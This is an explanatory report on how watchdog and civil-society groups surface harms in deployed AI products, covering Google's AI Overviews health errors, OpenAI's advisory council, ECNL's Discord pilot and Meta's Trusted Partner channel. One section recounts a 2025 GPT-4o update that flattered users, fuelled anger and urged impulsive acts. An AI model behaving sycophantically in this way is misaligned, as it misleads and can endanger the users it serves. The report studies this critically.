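# How watchdog and civil-society groups help find harms in AI products already in use

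## Who the watchdogs are and why companies consult them

Companies test chatbots, image generators and AI search tools before release, then learn of further faults once the public is using them. They learn of some of these faults from civil-society organisations, which are non-governmental, non-commercial groups that work for a cause or a community, such as patient charities, child-safety campaigns and human-rights bodies. A watchdog is a civil-society organisation that investigates companies and publishes what it finds. The practice of taking reports from such groups developed on social media platforms years before ChatGPT existed, and it now extends to deployed AI systems, meaning AI products that the public or customers already use.

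One such report came from the British Liver Trust, a charity for people with liver disease. In early 2025, it noticed the answer Google gave to people asking for the normal range of liver blood tests (British Liver Trust, 2026). The answer appeared above the search results in an AI Overview, a short summary that Google's AI composes from web pages. The Patient Information Forum's *Google AI Search results & the Health Sector*, a dossier that health charities compiled in May 2025, reports that three of the pages behind the answer were American and one was Indian, that both countries use different standards from Britain's, and that the figures could be off by as much as a factor of ten. The first summary was accurate only for adult men. Some people with serious liver disease have normal results anyway, so reassuring numbers could lead them to skip a follow-up appointment they need.

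The charities presented their dossier to Google in July 2025, according to the Patient Information Forum's *PIF to call for UK-wide framework for safe AI-generated health information*. The liver answer was still up when journalists investigated some months later. The Guardian's *‘Dangerous and Alarming’* (2026) reports that Google then removed the Overviews for two exact phrasings of the question, but "lft reference range" (LFT stands for liver function test) still brought one up. The British Liver Trust credits the joint campaign for the change. The dates suggest that the newspaper contributed at least as much, though nobody outside Google knows why the company acted.

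### The kinds of group

The British Liver Trust is a service charity, which means it exists to help patients, and it came across the fault because it knows what patients ask. That knowledge is hard to replace. In the same dossier, Pancreatic Cancer UK describes an Overview that contained advice to avoid high-fat foods, which many pancreatic cancer patients need to keep up the weight that treatment requires. The mental-health charity Mind tried "I'm being spied on", a common search among people in psychosis, and got a summary that focused on how to identify the spy. A tester without clinical experience might well have judged that answer helpful. Hotlines, which take public reports about one type of harm, such as images of child sexual abuse, have a similar advantage because they hear about new patterns early.

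Service charities mostly find faults by accident, though. The MS Society, a charity for people with multiple sclerosis, found a Google AI Overview that treated two separate diagnoses as successive stages of one disease. According to the dossier, the error "was only caught by chance". The charity corrected the answer without Google's help by publishing a web page on that exact question for the AI to draw on.

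Testing organisations actively look for harms in AI products. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that Common Sense Media, an American child-safety group, tested OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens extensively and called it an unacceptable risk. Advocacy organisations gather evidence to change a law or a company policy. A single group often does both. For example, *AI companies must stop putting people at risk*, a petition to lawmakers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, is based on the group's own tests of chatbots. Service charities sometimes test products too. The Eve Appeal, a British cancer charity, had people pose to ChatGPT as patients with symptoms of gynaecological cancers. A group that campaigns has a motive to find failures, so a reader should ask how it chose its questions, though the motive doesn't make its findings false.

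Digital-rights groups work on privacy, free expression and discrimination. They tend to care less about one wrong answer than about how a company designs its products and whom it consults. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, for example, complains in *Meaningful involvement of civil society in the AI lifecycle* that developers typically consult the people most affected only after building the product, when the basic choices are hard to undo.

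The watchdogs also include women's associations, minority-language radio stations, tenants' unions and other community groups in places where the company has no staff. *Guidance for Inclusive AI*, from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that large technology companies founded, distinguishes intermediaries from members of the affected community. Intermediaries, such as research institutes and technology-policy groups, know a community's problems through study or advocacy and can explain them in terms that engineers follow. Community members know the problems at first hand. A company can find intermediaries easily because they have reputations and often former technology staff, but it has to search for a village association. So the groups with the most local knowledge are probably the ones a company hears from least, unless an intermediary passes on what they know.

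### Why a company's own tests miss harms

OpenAI has published an unusually frank account of one such miss, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. Its answers flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. The update had scored well on the standard test sets, and people seemed to like it in a trial with a small share of users. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. A few expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their concerns against the positive results and released the update, then began withdrawing it within days.

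Several weaknesses contributed to that episode. One is that testers look for the failures they can imagine. OpenAI writes that it had not made personal advice a primary focus, because it had seen much less of that use a year earlier. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues more generally that internal red teams, who attack a product on purpose to find its faults, are mostly adult technical professionals who test for what they can conceive of at their own stage of life. A 13-year-old or a person with dementia will use a chatbot in ways that such a team does not think to try.

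Differences in language and location make the problem worse. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study for the technology commission of Virginia's legislature, reports that around 7% of the world's languages are well represented on the internet. That figure concerns training data rather than testers, but a company is likely to be short of both for the same languages, because few of its staff can read a language with little text online. Testers can also miss problems in a language they share with users. The liver answer was in plain English, but a tester in California could have compared it with an American reference page and found nothing wrong.

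Some harms also cannot be tested for before release because the use that produces them does not exist yet. The makers of a tool with one purpose, such as software that reads X-rays, can test it for that purpose. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that a general-purpose model serves many tasks its developers may not foresee while building it. Products also change after release, as GPT-4o did when it was updated, so an assessment of the launch version goes out of date.

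The people who run the tests also work for a firm that wants to release the product. *The Watchtower Imperative* argues that teams under pressure to release have little reason to bring in clinicians or specialists in child development, and concludes that self-evaluation is "structurally incapable of ensuring safety". That is too strong as a general claim, because OpenAI spotted the sycophancy itself from two days of early usage data and user feedback. Its account supports the narrower claim that commercial signals can mislead. Users' thumbs-up ratings had probably helped to make the model more flattering, and OpenAI then decided to release it because users liked it. A patient reassured by a wrong liver range has no reason to press thumbs-down either. Outside groups can add most when a harm pleases users or when users can't recognise it.

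Companies' own monitoring detects few of the AI failures that become public. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) records who detected each of 480 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Internal monitoring detected 24 of them, or 5%. The other 456 came to light through journalists, users, researchers, regulators or court proceedings. Mumtaz and colleagues warn that faults a company finds and repairs quietly rarely reach a public database, so 5% is not the share of all harms that companies catch. They also don't count watchdogs separately from other outsiders.

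### What only the company knows

Watchdogs also lack information that companies have. A charity can show that an answer is wrong, but not how many people saw it. When the liver story broke, a Google spokesperson told Gizmodo that the "vast majority" of AI Overviews provide accurate information. That may be true, but only Google could check it. Measuring a harm's prevalence, meaning how often it occurs in real use, normally requires the company's own records. According to OpenAI's account, such records include ratings, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use, and the results of trials on small groups of users. Outsiders see none of these, nor the notes of the tester who thought that something felt off.

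JCOTS calls this imbalance information asymmetry, and says it forces independent researchers to gather their own data slowly and often indirectly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that published test results rarely give the exact test conditions or reveal whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. The paper accepts that some details should stay confidential for security or commercial reasons, and proposes that auditors see them under strict terms. Most watchdogs have nothing close to such an arrangement. In the chapters that follow, "access" means what a company lets an outsider see or use, from the public product alone up to the company's logs, internal tests and staff.

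### Why companies ask

The practical case for consultation is that each side has information the other lacks. According to the Partnership on AI, companies also have other motives. Product teams want a better product, executives want market share and customers' trust, public-relations staff want a good story, and some employees care about the communities concerned. Regulation also encourages companies to consult. Any of these motives can lead to a real conversation, but none gives the outside group power over the result. The sponsoring company can end the engagement at any time, and it keeps the information it collects and decides how to use it.

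People in this field therefore value independence, meaning that a group can choose what to examine and publish what it finds without needing the company's money or goodwill. An independent group can still have a stake in the outcome. In a survey of 62 organisations for the Patient Information Forum's *Nearly half of PIF members report misinformation in AI overviews*, nearly half had seen errors about their subject in AI summaries, and more than six in ten had lost visits to their own websites since the summaries arrived. One in ten said that falling traffic was hurting their income. When the charities ask Google to rank verified British health sources first, the change would protect patients and also bring readers back to the charities. That interest doesn't alter the fact that the liver ranges were wrong.

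Companies are also expected to consult outsiders under the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The principles apply to businesses everywhere but are not binding law. Under Principle 18, a company assessing its risks to human rights should draw on internal or independent outside expertise and hold "meaningful consultation with potentially affected groups and other relevant stakeholders", in keeping with its size and the nature of its operations. According to the official commentary, companies should consult those people directly or, where that is not possible, consider alternatives such as "credible, independent expert resources, including human rights defenders and others from civil society". Practitioners often shorten this to "credible proxies", a phrase that the principle and its commentary do not use.

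Companies do best to consult the affected people themselves, with watchdogs as a substitute. The United Nations' interpretive guide to the principles values organisations that "legitimately convey the perspectives" of those affected. It also advises companies against handing such conversations over entirely to outside experts, since a company that does so never learns to understand the people concerned. The guide was written largely with mines, farms and factories in mind, where the affected people live near a site and a manager can go and meet them. A chatbot's hundreds of millions of users are not gathered around a site in this way. AI companies will therefore inevitably rely heavily on watchdogs, which makes it important to check whether a given group really does speak for the people it names.

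### From finding to fix

A finding has to pass through five steps before it protects anyone, and the liver case went through all of them, unevenly.

1. **A group notices a harm.** The British Liver Trust did so in early 2025.
2. **The group reports it.** The charities wrote up their examples in May and presented them to Google in July.
3. **The company assesses the report.** It has to decide whether the answer is wrong, how serious the error is and how many people it reaches. Google showed little of this stage. Asked about other health summaries that it had left in place, it told The Guardian that its clinicians had found the information in many instances "not inaccurate".
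4. **The product changes.** Google stopped showing Overviews for two phrasings of the question.
5. **Someone checks that the change worked.** The Guardian typed in variants, and some of them still produced a summary.

The Guiding Principles give the company responsibility for most of this sequence. It should act on what its assessment finds (principle 19), track whether the response works, using feedback from inside and outside the company (principle 20), and be ready to explain publicly what it has done (principle 21). Principle 21 calls for accountability, which means that whoever makes a decision must explain it to others who can impose consequences if the explanation is poor. Watchdogs should be accountable in the same way for their decisions about what to test and whom to accuse.

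Social-media companies have worked through these steps for longer, but only some of their experience applies to AI products. A reported post is a fixed object that a moderator can open, judge and delete, but an AI answer can change each time someone asks the question. The health charities found it "virtually impossible" to get the same summary twice, even with identical wording, so a company may fail to reproduce a fault that a charity has reported in good faith. The fifth step becomes harder for the same reason. Anyone who retyped the British Liver Trust's original question in January 2026 would have concluded that Google had solved the problem.

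## Consultation and advisory bodies

The health charities took their dossier to Google uninvited. Companies also invite outsiders to advise them, and usually decide whom to ask, what to show them and which questions are open for discussion. A company may appoint a standing council, commission a study of how its product affects people's rights, hold workshops, or ask specialists to try to make the product do things it shouldn't. Outsiders can raise a problem this way before it becomes a public complaint, but the company seldom has to act on it.

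### Standing councils

OpenAI set up an advisory council on wellbeing in October 2025 and chose its members. According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), they help the company define healthy interaction with AI and meet its teams regularly to discuss how ChatGPT should behave in sensitive situations. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* named eight members at the launch, most of them university researchers. OpenAI's page now lists six, without Sara Johansen of Stanford and Andrew Przybylski of Oxford, and does not explain the difference.

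OpenAI's council is strong on research but weaker on the knowledge that service charities have. One member, Mathilde Cerioli, works for everyone.AI, a nonprofit concerned with children and AI. ICT&health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT* pointed out that no member specialised in suicide prevention, although more than forty experts had called for such expertise a month earlier.

OpenAI had informally consulted several council members before appointing them. It credits them with helping to decide which parental controls to build first and with softening the tone of the message a parent receives when a teenager appears to be in distress. These effects on the product are real but modest, and OpenAI is the only source for them. Its announcement includes the sentence "We remain responsible for the decisions we make," but doesn't mention pay, confidentiality or any duty to answer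 the council's advice.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would get an erotic "adult mode" hours after the company introduced its council of wellbeing advisors. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal, the members objected unanimously when OpenAI briefed them on the plan less than three months later, in January 2026. They expected some users to become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and minors to get past the age checks, and one member warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told them that it would go ahead.

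The worry about minors was well founded. OpenAI's age-detection software had at times classed about 12% of minors as adults, and ChatGPT had roughly 100 million under-age users a week. OpenAI postponed the feature in early March and shelved it later that month with no release date, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Employees had also objected, engineers could not reliably keep illegal scenarios out of the text, and some investors saw little profit compared with the damage the feature might do to the company's reputation. The Next Web thought the investors may have settled the matter. The council's advice was sensible, but it's hard to say how much it influenced the decision. The public learned of the advice only because a newspaper found out about it.

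### Impact assessments and workshops

A human rights impact assessment is a study of how a product may affect people's rights, and it normally includes interviews with the groups at risk. A company either carries it out itself or hires a consultancy such as BSR (Business for Social Responsibility). BSR's *Conducting Stakeholder Engagement* treats talking to affected people as a foundation of a company's responsibility to respect human rights. But whoever runs the study picks the interviewees and decides how much of the product they see. The non-binding UN Guiding Principles expect the company to act on the findings. (Some laws do require risk assessments, and a later chapter covers them.)

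Meta's *Human rights report* for 2024 is an example of what outsiders can read after a consultation. Meta took its priorities for that year from its 2022 assessment, which identified eight areas of risk, from freedom of expression to health. The report lists examples of those risks beside examples of Meta's responses. One risk is that some languages and dialects are harder to moderate than others, and the matching response is a system that sends Arabic posts to moderators likely to know the dialect, including in Sudan. The system is a useful fix, but the entry does not record who raised the problem or whether they had asked for something else.

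Workshops are shorter and usually deal with one policy or product. Meta held six Policy Forums in 2024, where its own subject experts debated possible rule changes. Outside groups can influence such a meeting, but they depend on an employee to represent their opinions fairly. Meta also ran Community Forums to collect the public's views on questions with hard trade-offs.

### Testing by invitation

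Specialists can produce stronger evidence by testing a product than by giving opinions on it. Clinicians in OpenAI's Global Physician Network check how ChatGPT responds in realistic situations, including crises. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a set of test conversations that OpenAI developed with more than 80 licensed mental-health experts and published in September 2026. The benchmark is open, so a watchdog can run it on a rival's chatbot or on OpenAI's next one.

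Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, consults outside specialists in a process it calls policy vulnerability testing. Experts in subjects such as child safety, terrorism and mental health help identify where Claude might fail, and testers then try difficult prompts. Around the 2024 US election, Anthropic worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, to find out when Claude might give outdated information. It then added a banner that directed users with voting questions to a more reliable source. Outsiders can see that change, but only Anthropic can tell how many users had received a wrong answer before it.

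The most elaborate arrangement so far dates from November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four outside organisations brought in to evaluate its models and its systems for monitoring them. They work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. The published protocols cover the scope of the work, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication, all of which the announcement of the wellbeing council left out. However, all four are technical research organisations that study whether models behave as intended and whether the safeguards work. A charity that knows what liver patients ask would need a different arrangement to take part.

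### The Discord pilot

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and Discord, a chat service open to people aged 13 and over, have both written in some detail about a joint consultation. In December 2023 they announced that they would try out ECNL's framework for consulting outsiders about AI. Discord's Safety Machine Learning team builds software that flags harmful messages. ECNL (2023) planned to help that team as it brought large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, into child-safety flagging, user education and moderation. Discord would lead the project, though ECNL called it a co-creation. By the end, both partners described its subject more broadly as bullying and harassment, with a focus on teenagers.

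ECNL's *From theory to practice* (2025) reports that grants from the Mott Foundation and the Omidyar Network paid for ECNL's time, and that the organization took no funding from Discord. Discord paid for travel, venues and catering, and compensated the online participants. Some community participants received gift cards. ECNL found that arranging these things took a surprising amount of energy that it would rather have spent on the discussions.

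ECNL lists five rounds of consultation:

| When | Where | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | MozFest, Amsterdam | Technical experts in digital rights |
| September 2024 | Global Gathering, Lisbon | Advocates from the "Global Majority", roughly the world outside Europe and North America |
| October 2024 | Discord's headquarters, San Francisco | Specialists in AI and content moderation |
| January–February 2025 | Online | Young people |
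| February 2025 | RightsCon, Taipei | Content-moderation experts from the Asia-Pacific region |

Discord's *Designing safer player spaces with AI* counts six events. Discord may have counted the youth consultation twice because it ran over two months. Discord also says that casual players took part and that the teenagers came through partner organisations.

Three of the five rounds took place at gatherings that digital-rights people attend anyway. The notice for the first, MozFest's *ECNL X DISCORD* (2024), proposed using the festival's "unique participant base". This is an easy way to meet people from many countries, but it is unlikely to reach anyone who doesn't go to festivals about the internet. ECNL admits that it relied heavily on existing contacts and had little time to find new ones. This is hard for a small organisation to avoid, but it means that the village associations and tenants'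 unions discussed in the previous chapter were probably still missing.

ECNL had more access inside Discord than outside groups often get. The chief legal officer and the senior director of policy backed the project, and ECNL dealt directly with engineers, product staff and the policy department. It found that these conversations were franker about what the technology could do and the trade-offs of each design choice. Participants joined early, before there was much of a product to see. ECNL considers this the pilot's most important lesson, but it concedes that Discord had less concrete information to share as a result, so participants mostly discussed what kind of tool might help.

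Their advice, as Discord reports it, was mostly about context. Players insult each other as part of the fun, so software may mistake banter for abuse and miss quieter harassment. Teenagers' slang changes from week to week, and sarcasm can reverse what a message means. Discord concluded that it should keep updating its training data and testing its models against the way people currently talk. It also acknowledged the risk of flagging innocent messages, and the risk to people whose languages or dialects are scarce in the training data.

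Discord's use of this advice is much less clear. Discord says at the end of its own account that it is "actively reviewing these findings". ECNL writes that early involvement let its input influence several product areas, but does not name them. According to ECNL and SocietyInside's *Framework for Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025), Discord committed at the end of the pilot to build the feedback into its products and report on the changes. None of these accounts identifies a feature, rule or model that Discord changed as a result. Discord has since announced a Teen Council and a plan to extend teen-appropriate default settings to users worldwide, according to Better Internet for Kids. The consultation may have had some influence on those plans, but new online-safety rules for children are at least as good an explanation, since Discord first introduced the settings in Britain and Australia,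 which both have such rules.

ECNL ran a second pilot with the City of Amsterdam, which was developing "scan bikes", bicycles that carry an image-recognition system through public spaces. A panel of residents recommended visible markings such as lights and recognisable stickers, and the city added them. In a later summary of both projects, ECNL credits Amsterdam's consultation with "concrete system changes" but makes no such claim for Discord's. Changes to a classifier are harder to show than stickers on a bicycle, and a company may not want to tell harassers exactly how its filters work, but it could still publish a list of the recommendations it had accepted.

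ECNL stresses that the pilot was not an audit of Discord and acknowledges that it could make recommendations but had no power over decisions. It still describes the pilot warmly and hopes for more such partnerships. The pilot's success is best read as the shared opinion of the two organisations that ran it.

The pilot concerned AI that judges people's messages. The lessons about whom to invite and which staff to involve also apply to chatbots, which write their own messages. The advice about banter and slang applies only partly, because people advising on a chatbot also need to hold long conversations with it to see how it behaves.

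### ECNL's framework and its 2025 revision

ECNL wrote its framework with SocietyInside, a group that works on public trust in technology, after consulting more than 300 people and organisations. Under the framework, a consultation must have a purpose beyond the company's own interest, a process that participants can trust, and visible results.

A company that follows the framework first agrees the purpose with its staff and with outsiders, and finds a senior person who will defend the project. It then tells participants which decisions are already fixed, so that they can decline to take part. To choose whom to invite, it asks questions such as who cannot easily avoid the product. If it can't reach the people affected, it may turn to proxies, such as carers, researchers or representative organisations. After the discussions, it sends participants a record of which suggestions it has accepted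 and which it has rejected, with reasons. They may object, and the company should consider their objections before it finally releases the product.

The framework also calls for consultation to continue while people are using the product, because some effects are unexpected. The formal partnership with Discord ended before that stage, so the pilot did not test the part of the framework most relevant to harms from AI products already in use.

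Amari Porter, a fellow at ECNL, led the 2025 revision, which aims to make the framework more useful to engineers and to cover newer systems such as large language models. Outsiders should now have a say in the data as well as the product. They should help decide which data are necessary and look for items that reveal more than they seem to, such as the distance from a passenger's home to the airport, which may indicate ethnicity or income. Companies should keep change logs of what they altered and why, and open them to participants or the public. They should also offer training, for example in how to write prompts for a language model, so that people without a technical background can take part properly.

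To handle large volumes of feedback, the framework also suggests that companies remove details that would identify the speakers, then use machine learning to sort the comments into themes and groups of similar opinions. It warns that a simple vote among participants can drown out minorities. Ranking the responses by urgency allows more nuance, but the developers still decide what to implement.

The revision offers little that is specific to language models rather than to machine learning in general. In particular, it doesn't settle whom to consult about a model with so many possible uses. A company designing a harassment filter knows roughly whom to invite, but one with a general-purpose chatbot would have to invite almost everyone, or pick a few uses, such as health questions or homework, and accept that it will miss others.

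### How common is consultation?

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going public* (2023) examined how AI companies involved the public early in the current boom. The institute, a British research body, interviewed nine people who worked on public participation at commercial AI labs and three outside experts who knew the industry. The labs did this work ad hoc, without a common vocabulary or standards. It took a lot of time and money, managers had little incentive to support it, and commercial secrecy limited what staff could discuss. Some of the people responsible felt cut off from the teams that built the products. Interviewees also found it hard to involve the public in a model with no clear use, a problem the revised framework still has.

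Twelve interviews from 2023 can't show how common any of this is now. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025) reviews what 200 influential technology companies disclose about AI. The alliance is a nonprofit that rates large companies on social goals. In September 2024, 71 of the companies had published a set of AI principles, up from 52 a year earlier. The number with formal governance bodies, such as ethics committees, had risen from 19 to 41.

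The share of those published principles that explicitly mentioned human rights fell from 60% to 53%. The number of companies that mentioned human rights still rose, because many more companies had published principles. The alliance judged impact assessments for AI "severely underdeveloped". Companies that disclosed any assessments usually did so for a narrow use, and often left out the scope or the results.

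The alliance scores companies on published documents, so its scores may not reflect how much a company actually consults. It has more direct evidence from a coalition of investors and civil-society groups that it convenes, which asks companies for meetings about AI. Since 2022, 52 of the 76 companies in its tally have responded in some way, but the largest American cloud companies have mostly avoided dialogue, even though the coalition's investors manage $11.3 trillion. A smaller group, such as a patients' charity, may also struggle to get a meeting.

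### Participation-washing

Critics use the term "participation-washing" for consultation that makes a company look legitimate but changes nothing. This suspicion is common among the people companies invite. ECNL and SocietyInside collected their reasons for staying away, including "Why bother, nothing changes" and never learning what happened to their input. The charge can arise from cases like that of OpenAI's council, in which the company publicly introduced a panel of respected researchers, then told them it would go ahead with a product they unanimously opposed.

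Companies reply that consultation does change their products, and can give examples such as OpenAI's parental controls and Anthropic's election banner. Meta says its Community Forums helped it improve products and gave outsiders a greater say in its decisions. Soomin Jun, who works on AI safety at Discord, called the exchange with ECNL's participants "incredibly valuable". OpenAI also insists, reasonably, that it remains responsible for its own decisions. Advisers don't see the whole business and answer to nobody for the outcome, and a company would be less accountable if it could blame its council for a bad decision.

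Consultation can also fail without bad faith. Lindsey Andersen of BSR explains in the framework that civil-society groups often hear nothing back because the employees who ran the consultation aren't on the product team and lose track of the matter themselves once the consultation ends. Developers also worry about pressure to release quickly and are unsure what to do with the input. Outsiders can't distinguish this neglect from cynicism, and it takes up just as much of the participants' time.

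So a company's sincerity is the wrong thing to argue about. ECNL's *Framework for Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025), the web page announcing the revision, proposes a stricter test: engagement is meaningful only when it has concrete results, such as a significant change to a product or the withdrawal of one too risky to fix. By that standard, nobody outside Discord can yet tell whether the pilot succeeded. The test is a little too strict, since good advice may confirm that a design is sound or be outweighed by a better argument. A company that published the advice, its decision and its reasons would answer most of the criticism, even if it had rejected the advice. ECNL already turns down partnerships with AI developers that it believes cannot or would not consult people properly.

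A few outside bodies have real power. Meta's Oversight Board, an independent panel, can issue binding rulings on whether a particular post stays up. That model is difficult to copy for a chatbot because its answers vary. Advisory councils can't issue binding rulings, and the company that creates one can also close it.

Twitter disbanded its Trust and Safety Council in December 2022, less than two months after Elon Musk bought the company. The council, formed in 2016, had grown to around 100 organisations that advised Twitter on hate speech, child exploitation, self-harm and similar problems. Its members were volunteers with no authority over decisions. They were preparing for a meeting with Twitter staff when the company emailed them that the council no longer existed. OpenAI could end its wellbeing council just as quickly, because its announcement of the council sets no term for members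 and no procedure for closing it.

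## Direct reporting channels for partner organisations

A council such as OpenAI's gives advice when the company asks for it, but a group that has already found something harmful needs a way to report it and get an answer. Ordinary users have a report button, but on Facebook and Instagram they report millions of items a day, and an urgent report can easily get lost. Some companies therefore give selected outside groups a separate reporting route, called a partner channel. Meta's is the best documented. EU law has created another kind, in which regulators choose the groups and platforms must handle their reports first. Both kinds were designed for reporting posts, and researchers have proposed a different kind of report for faults in AI models.

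### Meta's Trusted Partner programme

Meta calls the groups in its programme Trusted Partners. In February 2023 it had 465 of them, covering 122 countries. Meta's *Bringing local context to our global standards* names Tech4Peace in Iraq and Defy Hate Now in South Sudan as local examples. Partners volunteer their time, although Meta gives grants to some of them.

Meta decides who can join. It explained its criteria in written answers printed in *Safety at Stake* (2023), a review of the programme by Internews, an international nonprofit that supports independent media and is itself a partner. A group should have experience of monitoring social media and represent people whom harmful content affects most. It must normally be a nonprofit and free of direct government control, though Meta makes exceptions for businesses in countries that barely allow charities to register. Meta's staff check each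 candidate's registration, press coverage and lawsuits. Since 2022 they have also reviewed new partners again after three to six months.

A partner sends Meta a report by email or through a tool inside the app, and gets an automatic confirmation. Staff on duty around the clock then rank the reports, putting any risk of imminent harm first and considering whether the country is in crisis or close to an election. They bring in a native speaker if the post isn't in English, and a specialist if it contains dangerous misinformation. If Meta's rules don't clearly settle the case, staff may also ask the team that writes them. Meta then removes the post, restores an account, disables a hashtag or does nothing, and is supposed to tell the partner what it decided.

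Small practical faults can stop reports from getting through. Meta accepted email only from addresses it had approved, and limited Internews to six for all the countries Internews covers. Messages from any other address disappeared, and the sender got no warning. One partner discovered that its only approved employee had left, so nobody there could report anything. The in-app tool avoids email, but staff have to use their personal accounts, which many refuse to do.

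Partners are most useful where Meta's software doesn't support the local language and ordinary users rarely report posts. One partner told Internews about posts that urged readers to go and "kiss" a named person, which everyone there understood as a call to kill. Some of Meta's rules depend on such local knowledge. For example, Meta removes false rumours that could contribute to imminent violence, and it relies on partners to judge whether a rumour is false and dangerous.

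Meta still makes the final decision, and partners say it sometimes ignores the expertise it asked for. One partner reported posts that falsely accused a man of belonging to Islamic State, including one with a doctored photograph. Meta replied that the posts didn't break its rules. It took them down only after the man was murdered and the partner sent Meta a news article about it. Internews withheld names and countries to protect the people it interviewed, so outsiders can't check this account or ask Meta about it.

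### How long partners wait

Internews had complained to Meta about slow replies since 2019. In 2021 it proposed a joint review, which Meta at first agreed to and then declined. Meta also refused to tell its other partners about the review, so Internews gathered evidence from the 24 it already knew, out of 465 partners in total.

Almost all the partners Internews interviewed had waited more than a month for a reply at some point, and more than a third had waited several months. Almost all had also sent reports that got only an automatic receipt. Internews itself waited 232 days to hear that Meta had decided posts containing hate speech and incitement against LGBT people didn't break its rules.

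After the Russian invasion in 2022, Meta usually answered partners in Ukraine within 24 to 72 hours. Partners in Ethiopia, where the Tigray war had killed hundreds of thousands of people, regularly waited weeks or months for a response to reports of similar threats and false rumours. Elsewhere, the partners who got the best service often skipped the official channel and messaged a contact at Meta on WhatsApp or Signal. One of them worried about losing their contact in a round of layoffs.

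Meta objected that such a small sample did not give an accurate picture of the programme. The objection is fair, since Internews could not draw its sample at random and partners with a grievance may have been keener to take part. The interviews prove that long waits happened, but not how common they were. Internews asked Meta for the average response time and the share of reports that got any response, which could have settled the question, but Meta provided neither.

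Meta's Oversight Board later ruled on a video from May 2023 in which people tried to break into a police cell in Haiti that held a suspected gang member. Someone in the video called for a lynching. A Trusted Partner reported the video 11 days after it appeared, and Meta took another eight days to remove it. The Board agreed that the video broke the rule against incitement, but thought that Meta should have left it up as newsworthy because so much time had passed. In December 2023, the Board recommended that Meta assess how quickly and effectively it deals with partners' reports.

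Meta responded by publishing figures for two quarters in *Measuring Performance of the Trusted Partner Channel*. The last row below is calculated from those figures.

| Measure | Q2 2022 | Q2 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of content reported | over 11,800 | over 49,200 |
| Cases resolved within five days | 69% | 81% |
| Median time to a final reply | 1.02 days | 0.87 days |
| Pieces of content sent for policy review | over 40 | over 600 |
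| Share of content sent for policy review | about 0.3% | about 1.2% |

A median of one day is compatible with some partners waiting months. The median is the middle value when cases are ordered from fastest to slowest, so it stays the same however long the slowest cases take. For example, if ten cases take 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 2, 4, 60 and 232 days, the median is 0.85 days and eight of the ten finish within five days, which is very close to Meta's result for 2024. The two slowest cases raise the average to about 30 days.

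The 232-day wait in that list was for a report Internews sent on 21 June 2022. Meta gives a median of about one day for that quarter. Another partner told Internews that it usually heard back within five days, but that around 20% of its reports took weeks or got no response, which also fits Meta's figures well.

The median may understate how long partners wait in other ways. A few partners send a large share of the reports, so fast replies to them can lower the median while other partners wait. Partners who have given up reporting don't affect it. Meta measures the time until its final reply and doesn't explain how it treats cases that never get one. Its regional figures cover whole continents, so they can't show whether Ethiopia has caught up with Ukraine.

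The proportion of cases that took longer than five days fell from 31% in 2022 to 19% in 2024, but the amount of reported content grew fourfold. If the number of cases grew at the same rate, about two and a half times as many took longer than five days in 2024 as in 2022. Internews had asked for targets for both the average and the longest wait. Meta still doesn't publish the longest wait, which matters more to a group reporting a death threat.

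### Do partners find new harms?

The share of reports that goes to policy review is the best available sign that partners tell Meta about harms it doesn't already know how to handle. Staff refer content to the policy team when it falls into a grey area of the rules, or when they need a judgement on whether it could lead to imminent violence. They don't need to refer an ordinary slur or scam. The share is more informative than the number of reports referred, which would have risen anyway as partners reported more. It is also more informative than how quickly Meta handles reports, which mostly reflects the company's staffing and organisation.

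By this measure, partners brought Meta about four times as many difficult cases per thousand reports in 2024 as in 2022. The evidence is weak, though, because Meta chooses what to refer and may have become more willing to refer cases. Fifty copies of one rumour may also count as fifty pieces of content, and a threat can be urgent without being new. Meta says these reports can lead to changes in its rules, but not how many they have led to. Even in 2024, almost 99% of what partners reported didn't go to policy review, so most of their work probably consists of finding violations of Meta's existing rules.

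The programme was still running in 2026, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), which lists it beside voluntary schemes at YouTube and Snapchat. How well it works now is unclear, because Meta's figures stop in mid-2024.

Fewer partners may be able to take part. The groups that reported most regularly to Meta did so through projects funded by aid donors, including USAID, the American development agency. The Trump administration has since cut 83% of USAID's programmes (King, 2026, *USAID files show Biden admin involvement with social media companies*). In November 2026 the administration also published emails between USAID and Facebook about removing content that threatened aid workers in Libya and Sudan. It presents the files as evidence that its predecessors "weaponized" the agency. Asking a company to protect aid workers seems reasonable, but a government that can make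 such requests privately could also use them against its critics.

### The EU's trusted flaggers

Meta can ignore a partner or close the programme whenever it likes. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on the duties of online platforms and search engines, gives outside groups known as trusted flaggers a legal right to priority for their reports.

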